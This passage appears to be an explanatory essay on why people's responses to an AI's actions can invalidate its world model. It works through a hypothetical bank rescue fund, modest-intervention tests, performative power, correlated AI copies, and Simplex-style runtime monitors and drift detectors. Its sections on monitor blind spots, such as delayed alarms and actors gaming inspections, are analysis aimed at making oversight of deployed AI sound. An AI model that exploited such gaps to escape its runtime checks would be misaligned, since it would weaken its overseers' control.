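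In all these calculations, the AI decides what it is unsure about before it acts. This matters in a puzzle Barlevy discusses, in which a hiker wakes up in a forest one mile from a straight road, with no idea which direction it is in. If she treats every direction as equally likely, she assumes that the road stays where it is while she looks for it. Barlevy points out that a hiker who believes in Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong will, would reject this assumption because she thinks the road's location depends on where she searches.

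A hiker who knows that a straight road is one mile away, but not in which direction, can follow a path that reaches it within about 6.4 miles. The path would work even if someone placed the road after seeing her plan, provided it was still one mile away. If they could place it two miles away, she might never reach it. Similarly, a worst-case rule can protect against people's responses to the AI, but only if the models it considered cover those responses.

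Choosing that set by a fixed distance from the reference model can fail badly. Suppose the reference model predicts that banks cut 0.6 units of cash for each unit of the fund, and the AI allows their average cash to differ from this prediction by up to 0.9 units. This allowance corresponds to a relative entropy of 0.1 per bank if each bank's cash has a standard deviation of 2 units. The smallest fund that is safe within the allowance is 12.25 units. But if the banks actually cut 0.8 units for each unit of the fund, they will hold 2.45 units less than predicted and be 1.55 units short.

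The allowance of 0.9 units would have been enough for a fund of 4, but the error grows with the fund. Records from before the fund can't show this, because with no fund, models with cuts of 0.4 and 0.8 both predict 12 units of cash.

Brainard's rule can allow for this growth in doubt if the AI knows how fast it happens. In the example with a gap of 10, let the standard deviation of b be 0.05u, so that it reaches 0.5 at full strength. The best action is then about 7.7 instead of 8, because doing less also makes the effect of each unit more certain. This supports modest interventions, but it depends on an estimate of how quickly the doubt grows, which the AI may not have.

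The right range also depends on whether people know about the policy. Banks that have never heard of the fund won't cut anything, so a secret trial could produce a narrow range that is useless once the fund is public. Kitagawa and Martinalli partly allow for this by estimating the effects of surprises and announcements separately.

People can also respond to the AI's caution. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023) show that a central bank's caution can be self-defeating. If the bank takes people's expectations as given, doing less is justified. But if people know it will do less, they expect inflation to miss the target, which makes inflation harder to control.

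A simple version of this argument uses Brainard's numbers. The bank closes 80% of any gap, so it would reduce a gap of 10 to 2. Businesses expect this and raise their prices by 2 more, which widens the gap to 12. The bank acts more strongly but still leaves 20%, so businesses raise their prices again. This continues until the gap is 12.5. The bank then acts at 10, which would have closed the original gap, but inflation still misses the target by 2.5 on average.

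The average squared miss is now 31.25, compared with 25 if businesses had believed from the start that the bank would close the whole gap. Dupraz and colleagues conclude that a central bank would often do better to commit to ignoring its doubts about its own effectiveness.

With the rescue fund, expected caution has the opposite effect, because banks that expect a smaller fund keep more cash. If they cut their cash by 0.6 units for each unit they expect in the fund, they hold about 6.5 units with Brainard's fund of 9.2, compared with 6 units with a fund of 10. The extra half unit only partly offsets the smaller fund, so the cash and the fund together are still about 0.3 units short.

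## Does acting on a small scale keep the model valid?

A rescue fund of 9.2 units, the size that Brainard's rule recommends, gives banks a good reason to hold less cash. With a fund of 0.1 units, they would hold 11.94 units instead of 12, so a model that ignored their response would be off by only half a percent. An AI could therefore try to keep its model true by acting on such a small scale that people have almost nothing to respond to, like a price-taker in a market.

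Acting on a small scale works well if the AI can do its job without changing anyone else's behaviour, for example by telling one farmer when to sell her wheat. But the rescue fund has to close a gap of 4 units per bank, and a fund of 0.1 closes only 0.04 of it.

If an AI's job allows it to act on a small scale, someone still has to decide how small its actions must be to keep the model valid. Economists have compared a policy change with the policymaker's usual behaviour, and computer scientists have measured how much an actor could change what other people do.

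### Modest interventions

Central banks often want to know what would happen if they set interest rates a little differently. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, worked out when banks can predict this from past data despite the Lucas critique. In their theory, people can't see which policy the central bank is following, so they infer it from what the bank does. If a change looks like the bank's usual variation, people have no reason to think the policy is new, and the relations in that data should still hold. Leeper and Zha call such a change modest.

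Their test treats the change as a series of surprises e₁, …, e_K, one for each month, measured in standard deviations of the bank's past surprises. Let Cₛ be the effect on prices, or some other outcome, s months after a surprise of size one. After K months, the total effect is

η = C_{K−1}e₁ + … + C₁e_{K−1} + C₀e_K

The modesty statistic divides this by its usual standard deviation:

η / √(C₀² + C₁² + … + C_{K−1}²)

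The change is modest if the statistic is well inside the range from −2 to 2. Under the usual policy, the statistic would fall outside that range only about 5% of the time.

Suppose a surprise of one standard deviation always raises prices permanently by the same amount. If the bank repeats a surprise of size a, measured in standard deviations, for K months, the statistic is a√K. A surprise of two-thirds of a standard deviation is unremarkable in any single month, but the statistic reaches 2 after nine months and 4.6 after four years. If the surprise is half as large, the statistic still reaches 2 after three years.

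Leeper and Zha simulated an economy in which the money supply grew by either about 3% or about 13% a year, depending on the policy. People began 98% sure that the slower policy was in force. After four years of monthly surprises from the central bank, each two-thirds of a standard deviation, they were only 4% sure, and their new expectations had cancelled out nearly all of the boost to output. When the bank concentrated the same total in the first four months, people quickly became almost certain that the policy had changed, but they changed their minds back when the surprises stopped. After four years, their expectations had very little effect on output.

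A small action that continues for years can therefore reduce a model's accuracy more than a large, brief one. This is a problem for any AI that tries to be safe by taking small actions, because it will usually take them every day.

Leeper and Zha also applied the test to the United States, using monthly data from 1959 to 1998. The table gives the statistic for three policies the Federal Reserve could have considered in the 1990s.

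| Policy | Output | Prices | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the interest rate at 8.20% for four years from September 1990 | −7.09 | −4.51 | 6.69 |
| Raise the rate to 8.95% by November 1990 and keep it there until January | −0.69 | −1.49 | 0.04 |
| Raise the rate from February to May 1994, as the Fed actually did | −0.28 | −0.53 | 0.07 |

Holding the rate still fails the test by a wide margin, even though it may sound like the most cautious policy. The Fed normally changes its rate as the economy changes, so people would notice if it stopped. The increase in late 1990 passes, although Leeper and Zha estimate that it would have raised the chance of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%. A modest action can still do a lot of harm, because the test only checks whether the model can predict that harm.

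The test sometimes gives false alarms. When Leeper and Zha made the two simulated policies more alike, four years of small surprises still scored above 3, but people's beliefs hardly moved. Missing a real change in beliefs is more serious than a false alarm, which only makes an AI more cautious than necessary. They acknowledge that the statistic can mislead if people don't firmly believe in the current policy from the start.

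The theory also assumes that people learn only from what the central bank does. But if an AI publishes its policy, banks can respond to the whole plan on the first day, however small the first step is. Harrison (2014), an economist at the Bank of England, recommends applying the same test to central banks' announcements and relying on a model's estimates only if the announcement is unlikely to change people's beliefs about how the central bank sets policy. Announcing a country's first rescue fund would change those beliefs. The fund has also always been zero, so there is no usual variation to compare it with.

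### Measuring an actor's influence

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a firm could change the behaviour of the people it deals with. Let z(u) be the data on person u now, and z_f(u) the data there would be if the firm took action f. The firm's performative power is

P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

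where dist is a measure of the difference between two pieces of data, and E averages over chance. If the government can set any fund up to 5 units, it can change the average bank's cash by up to 3 units, so P is 3. If the law caps the fund at 0.1 units, P is 0.06.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power, P, gains little by taking people's responses into account. If it ignores those responses and trains its model on existing data, its average loss is at most 4LP higher than the lowest it could achieve, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. With L = 1 and P = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.04. They compare such a firm to a price-taker, a firm too small to affect the market price.

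This result has two weaknesses as a basis for a safety proof. First, it requires a finite L, but a bank that survives the crisis with 16 units of cash would fail with 15.99, so a tiny change in cash can cause the whole loss. Second, the definition averages over people. If one bank in 400 responds to a policy by lending out all 12 units of its cash and the others do nothing, the average change is 0.03 units. A guarantee that every bank will survive requires a limit on the largest change at any bank.

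Researchers can measure performative power without a full model of the market. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) tested how much a search engine can redirect people by rearranging its results. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly changed the order of their results, and made about 57,000 searches over five months.

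Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. For searches where Google normally shows ads or shopping boxes, moving the top result down and adding those features reduced its clicks by 66%. A model that treated people's choice of websites as fixed would badly mispredict what happens when Google changes its ranking.

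Even these large numbers cover only part of the response. A website owner wouldn't notice a change that affected 80 people. If Google made the same change for everyone, owners who lost 42% of their visitors from search might redesign their sites, buy advertising or go out of business.

### What small trials miss

In 1998, James Heckman, Lance Lochner and Christopher Taber simulated a $500 increase in tuition subsidies for American students. If wages stayed the same, college attendance would rise by 5.3%. But a larger supply of graduates would lower their wages relative to other workers', making college less attractive. Once wages had adjusted, attendance would rise by only 0.46%.

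The second figure depends on a model of how wages respond, so it may not be exact. But a trial that gave the subsidy to a hundred students could not have corrected the first figure, because a hundred extra graduates are too few to change wages.

A small trial can also underestimate the full-scale response. In the trial of the rescue fund, the four banks responded half as strongly as they would once their competitors had the fund too. An AI therefore can't correct for scale by always adjusting the response it measured in the same direction.

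A trial's length matters as well as its size. Suppose the government offers one bank a fund of 5 units for six months. The bank could lend out 3 of its 12 units of cash, but its loans last five years and it would need the cash back when the trial ended. So it keeps all 12 units, and the AI records no response. The AI concludes that a permanent fund of 4 units is enough for every bank, although that fund would leave each of them 2.4 units short in a crisis.

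The pilot was both safe and uninformative because the bank had no reason to adapt. But a temporary policy can provoke a stronger response than a permanent one, as with Lucas's tax credit, in which case a short trial would exaggerate the effect.

### Expanding one step at a time

The AI could instead expand a policy gradually and measure how people respond at each step. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, show how to do this with a guarantee at every step. Their method adjusts a single threshold λ, such as how strict a lender is. It starts from a value that is known to be safe, then lowers λ in steps. Before each step, it uses the data collected under the current threshold λₜ₋₁ to find the lowest new threshold λ for which

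R̂(λₜ₋₁, λ) + c + τ(λₜ₋₁ − λ) ≤ α

Here α is the highest acceptable risk. The first term estimates the risk of the new threshold if people keep behaving as they do now. The second, c, allows for sampling error. The third allows for changes in people's behavior in response, and grows with the size of the step. The process ends when the next step would be too small to be worth taking.

Suppose a lender will accept losses of up to 5% on the loans it approves automatically. At first, staff review every application, so there are no losses from automatic approvals. If applicants don't change their behavior, each notch the lender loosens its threshold adds 0.3 percentage points to the loss rate. The lender allows another 0.2 points per notch for applicants' response to the change, plus 0.5 points in total for sampling error. It can loosen the threshold by nine notches, because 2.7 + 1.8 + 0.5 =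 5.

If the applicants' response adds 0.1 points per notch, the loss rate is 3.6%, and the lender can safely loosen by another 1.8 notches. If it adds 0.3 points per notch, the loss rate is 5.4%, and the first step has broken the guarantee.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of borrowers. A model estimated each applicant's chance of falling seriously behind on payments. The lender automatically approved applicants below a cutoff and sent the rest to human reviewers. Simulated applicants could lower their estimated risk by up to 0.3 if this would get them approved. The specification allowed at most 30% of all applicants to be automatically approved and then fall seriously behind, and the method had to meet it with 90% confidence.

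With 2,000 applicants at each step, the method's guarantee held whenever the margin τ was at least as large as the true sensitivity, which was at most 1.38. Some smaller margins, such as 0.5, also kept the final risk below the limit. Larger margins led to more, smaller steps.

The limit was looser than it sounds because Li and colleagues had balanced the data so that half of the applicants would fall seriously behind. The lender could automatically approve up to 60% of that half and stay within the limit. A second test used a more realistic rate of 6.4% and a limit on the worst tenth of losses. In that test, the method needed 10,000 applicants at each step because most borrowers caused no loss and so provided little information.

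The guarantee requires τ to be at least as large as the sensitivity, which is the most that the distribution of losses can shift per unit change in the threshold. Li and colleagues could calculate the sensitivity because they had written the rule for how applicants respond. They note that it is usually unknown in practice and suggest using knowledge of the subject to choose a high enough τ. Before acting, the lender therefore still needs an upper limit on how much people will respond. It can't get that limit from earlier steps, because applicants may ignore several small changes and then start hiring consultants once approval becomes easy enough to be worth the fee.

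People must also have time to respond before the next step. If applicants take a year to learn how to improve their scores, a lender that changes its threshold every month may make twelve changes before it sees the response to the first.

The method also needs a starting point that is known to be safe. A lender can start by sending every application to its staff, but every interest rate a central bank could set carries some risk.

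The rescue fund does have a safe starting point, at 16. The results below are for an AI that starts there and repeatedly cuts the fund to the amount the banks' cash doesn't cover.

| Step | Fund | Total before the banks respond | Cash after they respond | Total after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | – | 2.4 | 18.4 |
| 1 | 13.6 | 16 | 3.84 | 17.44 |
| 2 | 12.16 | 16 | 4.70 | 16.86 |
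| 3 | 11.30 | 16 | 5.22 | 16.52 |

When the AI started with a fund of 5 and increased it, the banks were short in every round. Here they always have enough, because they respond to a smaller fund by holding more cash. The AI doesn't need the figure of 0.6. If the banks cut their cash by 0.8 units for each unit of the fund, they hold no cash at the start, and the AI leaves the fund at 16.

This is the best case for acting in small steps, but it can fail. The government must be able to afford a fund of 16 at the start. Banks that understand the rule may also agree to hold no cash so that the fund stays large. If each bank lends out its 2.4 units just after the AI counts them, a fund of 13.6 leaves each bank 2.4 short.

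### Many copies of one AI

An AI that takes small steps may still have a large effect if thousands of copies take them at once. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of drivers leaving a concert whose navigation systems all show a country road as the fastest way home. Suppose the road has room for 500 extra cars and 5,000 drivers are leaving. If 5% of them take it, they save time, but if half of them do, they sit in a traffic jam. A proof that one phone's advice to one car is too small to affect the traffic therefore doesn't rule out a jam when thousands of phones give the same advice.

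Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, also use traffic as an example, and measure the influence of the whole platform that publishes the predictions. The influence of an AI's copies should likewise be measured together. In one of the markets that Hardt and colleagues study, people divide themselves evenly among C firms. If one firm changes its algorithm, it affects only 1/C of them, so its power shrinks as the number of firms grows. But if all the firms act together, they have as much power as a monopoly.

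Copies of one AI may act together without the agreement that firms normally need, because they have the same training and will often respond to the same news in the same way. The portfolio insurers of 1987 and the traders who copied Long-Term Capital Management together moved prices even though each traded separately.

Aaron Chatterji and colleagues reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week by July 2025. If one in a thousand of them asked it whether a certain bank was safe, and it advised them all to withdraw their money, 700,000 customers could try to do so in the same week, even though each conversation would involve too little money to matter to the bank.

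The effects of different copies may partly cancel out, as when one advises a buyer and another advises the seller. Giving the copies different instructions would help only if the instructions led to different decisions in a crisis, when caution may lead every copy to sell.

Competition between companies' AIs doesn't solve the problem either. Hardt and colleagues show that two competing firms can each have no performative power, because people would leave any firm that became more demanding. But if both firms made the same change, people would have nowhere else to go. Two companies' AIs could make the same change without an agreement if they had learned from similar data.

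### Who would enforce a limit?

The proof for each copy should therefore assume a limit on what all similar systems do together, and someone has to enforce that limit. A company that runs an AI on its own computers can count the copies and restrict their combined trades. It can't do this if it has published the model for anyone to download, and it usually can't see what its competitors' systems are doing. A regulator could collect the figures from everyone, but would have to decide which systems are similar enough to count together.

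American futures regulation offers a partial precedent. It limits how many contracts of certain kinds a trader may hold, and generally adds together the accounts that one person controls. A similar rule would apply to one owner with a thousand copies of an AI, but not to a thousand owners who use the same AI.

Even a regulator that knew about every copy would have to choose how to divide the limit. Suppose 1,000 AIs trade in the market and together can safely sell $10 billion of futures in a day. Each could have a fixed allowance of $10 million. But if only 50 clients needed to sell that day, their AIs could sell a total of $500 million, although the market could safely absorb twenty times as much. A shared count of sales would let them use the whole limit, but then everyone would have a reason to sell before the others when little of it was left.

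A company that obeys a limit may lose customers to one that doesn't, so voluntary limits are unlikely to last where acting on a larger scale is profitable. Limits also reduce the benefit to the public, since an AI that could balance electricity supply for a whole country would do much less good if it managed only one town.

Acting on a small scale also conflicts with the hope, held by defenders of guaranteed-safe AI, that many narrow applications would together cover a wide range of problems. If a thousand verified systems each handle a small part of a country's lending, they may together decide who gets credit. Each system's proof could assume that the other lenders' behavior is fixed, and all the proofs would fail if the systems tightened their standards in the same week.

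## How would anyone notice that people's responses had broken the model?

If a thousand lending systems tightened their standards in the same week, people would have to watch lenders and borrowers to notice, because the systems' proofs wouldn't show it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a runtime monitor for this, which checks during deployment whether the world model allows what is happening. If not, a simpler backup system takes over from the AI.

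They also suggest approving the AI for a limited period, after which it has to stop or move to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A short period makes the proof easier because people have less time to respond. Suppose banks can cut their cash by at most 0.2 units a week. The original rescue fund of 5 units had a margin of one unit, so the verifier could safely approve it for five weeks. By then the banks may have only 11 units each, and the verifier can't approve a fund of 5 for even one more week, so the government needs something safe to switch to.

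### Switching to a backup

Engineers already use such switches in machines. In the Simplex architecture, a capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler, verified one takes over before anything goes wrong. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies this to machines run by neural networks. Its monitor can check the machine's state, the network's behaviour or both.

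*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a version in which even the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance. For a self-driving car, each step would go like this.

1. The main controller proposes a command, such as speeding up.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with this command and then makes the car safe, for example by pulling over and stopping.
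3. A decision module checks that the whole plan is safe under every disturbance the model allows, and that the car can stay at the end of the plan forever.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.
5. The main controller regains control once one of its commands leads to a plan that passes.

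Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one. In one of their case studies, 15 F-16 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart. Without the module, the neural networks steering them caused a collision. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports experiments with a related design on a physical robot.

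The decision module needs an accurate model of the system. That is a reasonable requirement for an aircraft, but when the system includes people, their responses can make this model false too. A module that assumed banks always hold 12 units of cash would keep accepting plans based on a fund of 5. Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this problem in their self-driving example by giving the backup a smaller safety specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

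It is also unclear what "pulling over" would mean for a rescue fund. Suppose the banks have cut their cash to 9 units when the alarm goes off. If the government closes the fund, each bank will be 7 units short in a crisis, compared with 4 if the fund had never existed. If the government leaves the fund at 5, each bank will be 2 short. To have a backup that works without forecasting the banks' behaviour, the government needs a fund of 16 units per bank, so it has to keep another 11 available in case the alarm goes off.

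Ending a policy may not make the earlier model accurate again, because people remember the policy. Suppose the government closes its rescue fund slowly enough for the banks to rebuild their cash. The banks still know that it was once willing to rescue them. If they expect 2 units from a future rescue, they will hold 10.8 units of cash instead of 12, and the model from before the fund will still be wrong.

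### How long does it take to detect a change?

Economists have standard tests for whether a relation has changed. In 1960, Gregory Chow published one for a change on a known date, such as the day a government announces a fund. A researcher fits one equation to the whole record, then fits separate equations to the periods before and after the date. If the separate equations fit much better, the relation has probably changed. The test statistic is

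F = ((S − S₁ − S₂)/k) / ((S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k))

where S is the sum of squared errors for the single equation, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the separate ones, k is the number of coefficients in each equation and n is the number of observations. Suppose a researcher has 40 quarters of data on how banks' cash depends on interest rates. The single line has a sum of 120 and the two separate lines have a total of 80. With k = 2, F is 9. If nothing had changed, F would exceed about 3.3 only 5% of the time.

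The Chow test needs a fair amount of data from after the change. Lubik and Surico found that tests of this kind can also miss a change if the noise shrinks at the same time. A monitor that has to raise an alarm quickly can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up small deviations that would be unremarkable on their own.

Suppose the AI gets an estimate x of the banks' average cash each week, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 units. The CUSUM starts at zero, and each week it becomes

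Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (12 − xₜ) − 0.25)

The 0.25 keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. The alarm goes off when C exceeds 2.5. The table shows when this happens if the banks cut their cash steadily and the random errors are zero.

| Cut per week | Safety margin runs out | Alarm | Cash plus fund at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Week 20 | Week 15 | 16.25 |
| 0.1 | Week 10 | Week 10 | 16 |
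| 0.2 | Week 5 | Week 6 | 15.8 |
| 0.5 | Week 2 | Week 4 | 15 |

Faster cuts set off the alarm sooner, but by then the banks are further below the 16 units they need. If parliament then takes four weeks to approve more money, banks that cut 0.2 units a week will be one unit short when it arrives.

Lowering the alarm limit from 2.5 to 1.5 would bring the alarm in the third row forward to week 5. But false alarms would then occur about once every two years instead of once every 18, and each one would make the government switch to its expensive backup.

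Engineers handle such delays by switching early. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which adds a safety margin based on how fast the system can change and how long each time step lasts. If banks can cut at most 0.2 units a week, and noticing and acting take ten weeks in total, the margin has to be 2 units, so the fund has to be 6 instead of 5. But if banks can lend out 3 units overnight, each bank will already be short when the alarm goes off, even if that happens within a week. A monitor can therefore support a guarantee only if someone can show how fast people can respond.

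Some monitors are slower to detect a change because of what they measure. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests a model's average risk since deployment. If the risk is 1% for 90 weeks and then 11% for ten weeks, the average is only 2%.

### Does the relation survive changes in policy?

A relation can stay stable for years because the policy never changed. In 1993, Robert Engle and David Hendry published tests for a more demanding property, super exogeneity. A policy variable is super exogenous for a relation if researchers can estimate the relation without modelling how policymakers set the variable, and the relation stays the same when policymakers change how they set the variable.

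To test this for a rescue fund with a long history, a researcher would first model how governments chose its size and find when their rule changed. She would then add the surprises and rule changes to the equation for the banks' cash:

cash = a − b × fund + d × surprise + e × rule change + noise

If d and e are close to zero, the banks respond to the fund in the same way whichever rule is in force. If banks cut their cash by 0.2 units per unit of the fund when governments chose its size unpredictably, but by 0.6 when governments followed a published rule, the added terms will help explain the banks' cash and the relation will fail the test.

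Ericsson and Irons found that British money demand stayed stable while the processes behind it changed, which is evidence of this kind. Passing the test is much better evidence for a social model than a good forecasting record, but the test covers only the kinds of policy change in the data.

### Did the AI cause the change?

Even a fast alarm doesn't show what caused the change. Banks might cut their cash because of the fund, because interest rates rose or because a competitor entered the market. A fault in the reporting software might also lower the reported figure. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that population changes and data faults can produce the same shift, so detecting the shift doesn't show how it affects the model.

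Computer scientists call such changes drift, and performative drift if the model's own use causes them. Ordinary drift detectors compare new data or errors with old ones, but neither comparison identifies the cause. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) adds that detectors based on prediction errors can be late, especially when the drift is gradual, because the errors may grow only after the data have changed.

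The remedy depends on the cause. If interest rates caused the fall in cash, the AI can simply refit its model, but if the fund caused it, the first few refitted funds will again be too small. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) also warns that the usual remedy of learning from new data as it arrives may not work for performative drift.

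Hospitals have a similar problem with models that predict which patients will soon need to return, because extra care can make a correct warning look wrong. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares monitoring based on doctors' ordinary decisions with monitoring based on patients randomly assigned a follow-up appointment. Random assignment keeps a patient's predicted risk from influencing the care she gets.

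A hospital can also monitor only the patients who get standard care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) presents a CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure that limits false alarms even as the model and doctors' reactions to it change. It finds that using only standard-care patients works best if doctors' decisions don't hide the cases where the model has become much worse. If every patient in a failing group gets extra care, the standard-care data include nobody from that group.

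### Testing for the model's own influence

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces CheckerBoard, a method designed specifically to detect performative drift. For example, if creditworthy people who get a loan encourage others like them to apply, a lender could use CheckerBoard to detect this.

1. It divides applicants into two groups, for example by income. For 1,000 applications, it approves everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other. It then swaps the groups and keeps alternating.
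2. It compares the first 100 and the last 100 applications in each period. If approvals attract similar people, the share of creditworthy applicants among those it approves should rise during the period.
3. It uses a statistical test to check whether the changes after correct decisions differ from the changes after incorrect ones.

Because the lender chooses the pattern, an outside event is unlikely to match it. A recession might change who applies, but its effect wouldn't normally reverse each time the lender swaps the groups.

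Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this on simulated data, with 100,000 cases in each run and 50 runs for each setting. Longer periods made detection easier because the feedback had more time to build up. With no performative drift, the method still reported it in 0% to 20% of runs. That can be far above the 1% significance level they used, though they consider it low. Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps.

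Most of the simulations used self-fulfilling feedback. In a smaller set with self-defeating feedback, which is closer to the rescue fund, the method detected the two strongest effects in at least 94% of runs and a weaker one in half. It detected the weakest in only 4%, while it raised a false alarm in 10% of runs with no effect.

They also compared CheckerBoard with two ordinary drift detectors. One, which looks for changes in the data, did better than CheckerBoard when paired with a model that caused strong drift, but it can't separate performative drift from other kinds. The other looks for rising errors and never detected the drift, because the feedback could make the model's predictions more accurate.

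No real dataset with confirmed performative drift was available, so Gower-Winter and colleagues added simulated feedback to three existing datasets. The CheckerBoard method detected nearly all effects except the weakest in the drinking water and loan data. It failed completely on the credit card data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. Bank failures are also rare, so the method would probably have the same difficulty with them.

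The method also works only while the data are still changing. When the researchers let an ordinary model handle some of the cases, that model could bring the system to a stable state, and there was then no drift to detect. Similarly, once the banks have settled at 9 units of cash, a monitor that treats the current level as normal will detect no problem.

CheckerBoard's main drawback is that the lender has to treat people according to a pattern instead of its best prediction. Suppose 8,000 out of 10,000 applicants would repay a loan. If the pattern approves half of those who would repay and half of those who wouldn't, the lender rejects 4,000 people who would have repaid and lends to 1,000 who won't. If a hospital assigned care this way, patients could die. Either could apply the pattern to only some people, but this generally makes the feedback harder to detect.

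Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, move the test to before deployment, while developers are still collecting data. They assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes. If an outcome occurs with probability p₀ after one prediction and p₁ after the other, each group needs about

N = 3.84 × (2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²) / (2(p₀ − p₁)²)

cases to detect the difference at the 5% level. If 10% of borrowers default after a low-risk prediction and 15% after a high-risk one, N is about 336. For 10% and 11%, it is about 7,200.

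With this many cases, the expected difference is only just large enough to pass the test, so the test will miss it about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about twice as many cases.

Suppose the government gives the fund to 200 banks and withholds it from another 200, and the fund raises a bank's annual chance of failure from 1% to 1.5%. By the same formula, detecting the increase would take about 3,800 bank-years of data from each group, or 19 years. Gower-Winter and Krempl call settings where the available sample is too small "regions of indistinguishability". Their basic test also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone, so opposite effects on large and small banks could cancel out.

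### What a monitor can miss

Perdomo showed that forecasts can steer outcomes and still pass every calibration test. A monitor therefore has to check whether the outcomes are acceptable, as well as whether they match the forecasts.

Some failures also stay hidden until a crisis. In an ordinary week, a bank's customers might withdraw 2 units, which the bank can pay whether it holds 12 units or 3. A monitor that recorded only withdrawals and missed payments would show nothing wrong through ten years without a crisis, and that record would make the model look more reliable. The monitor has to measure the banks' cash, because cash can fall years before anyone needs it.

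The banks can adapt to this too, for example by borrowing cash just before a scheduled inspection. The examiner in Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy reported in 2010 that the bank had done something similar with its accounts, using short-term deals to remove about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008. Inspecting at random times makes such preparation harder.

People can also adapt to the backup. If the banks know that an alarm will raise the fund from 5 units to 16, they may deliberately cut their cash to set it off, and the emergency plan then becomes the normal policy. The government therefore has to verify the backup on the assumption that banks expect to use it.

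### What should the monitor record?

In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving example, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and take backup action before a violation does harm. For the original rescue fund, monitors would check that every bank holds at least 11 units of cash and that crisis withdrawals are likely to stay below 16. Only assets that would still pay out in a crisis should count as cash.

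A comparison group can help show why cash is falling. Suppose covered banks cut their cash from 12 units to 10, while similar banks without the fund cut theirs from 12 to 11.2. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the fund caused 1.2 units of the fall. As in a small trial, competition between the two groups would make the fund's effect look smaller than it is. The government would also have to leave some banks unprotected during the comparison.

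The monitor should also record signs that people have learned the policy, because these may appear before their behaviour changes much. Banks might mention the fund in their lending plans, consultants might sell advice on how to qualify for it, or bank treasurers might start asking how quickly it pays out. These signs don't show how much the banks will reduce their cash, but any of them would be a good reason to count that cash more often and shorten the next approval period.
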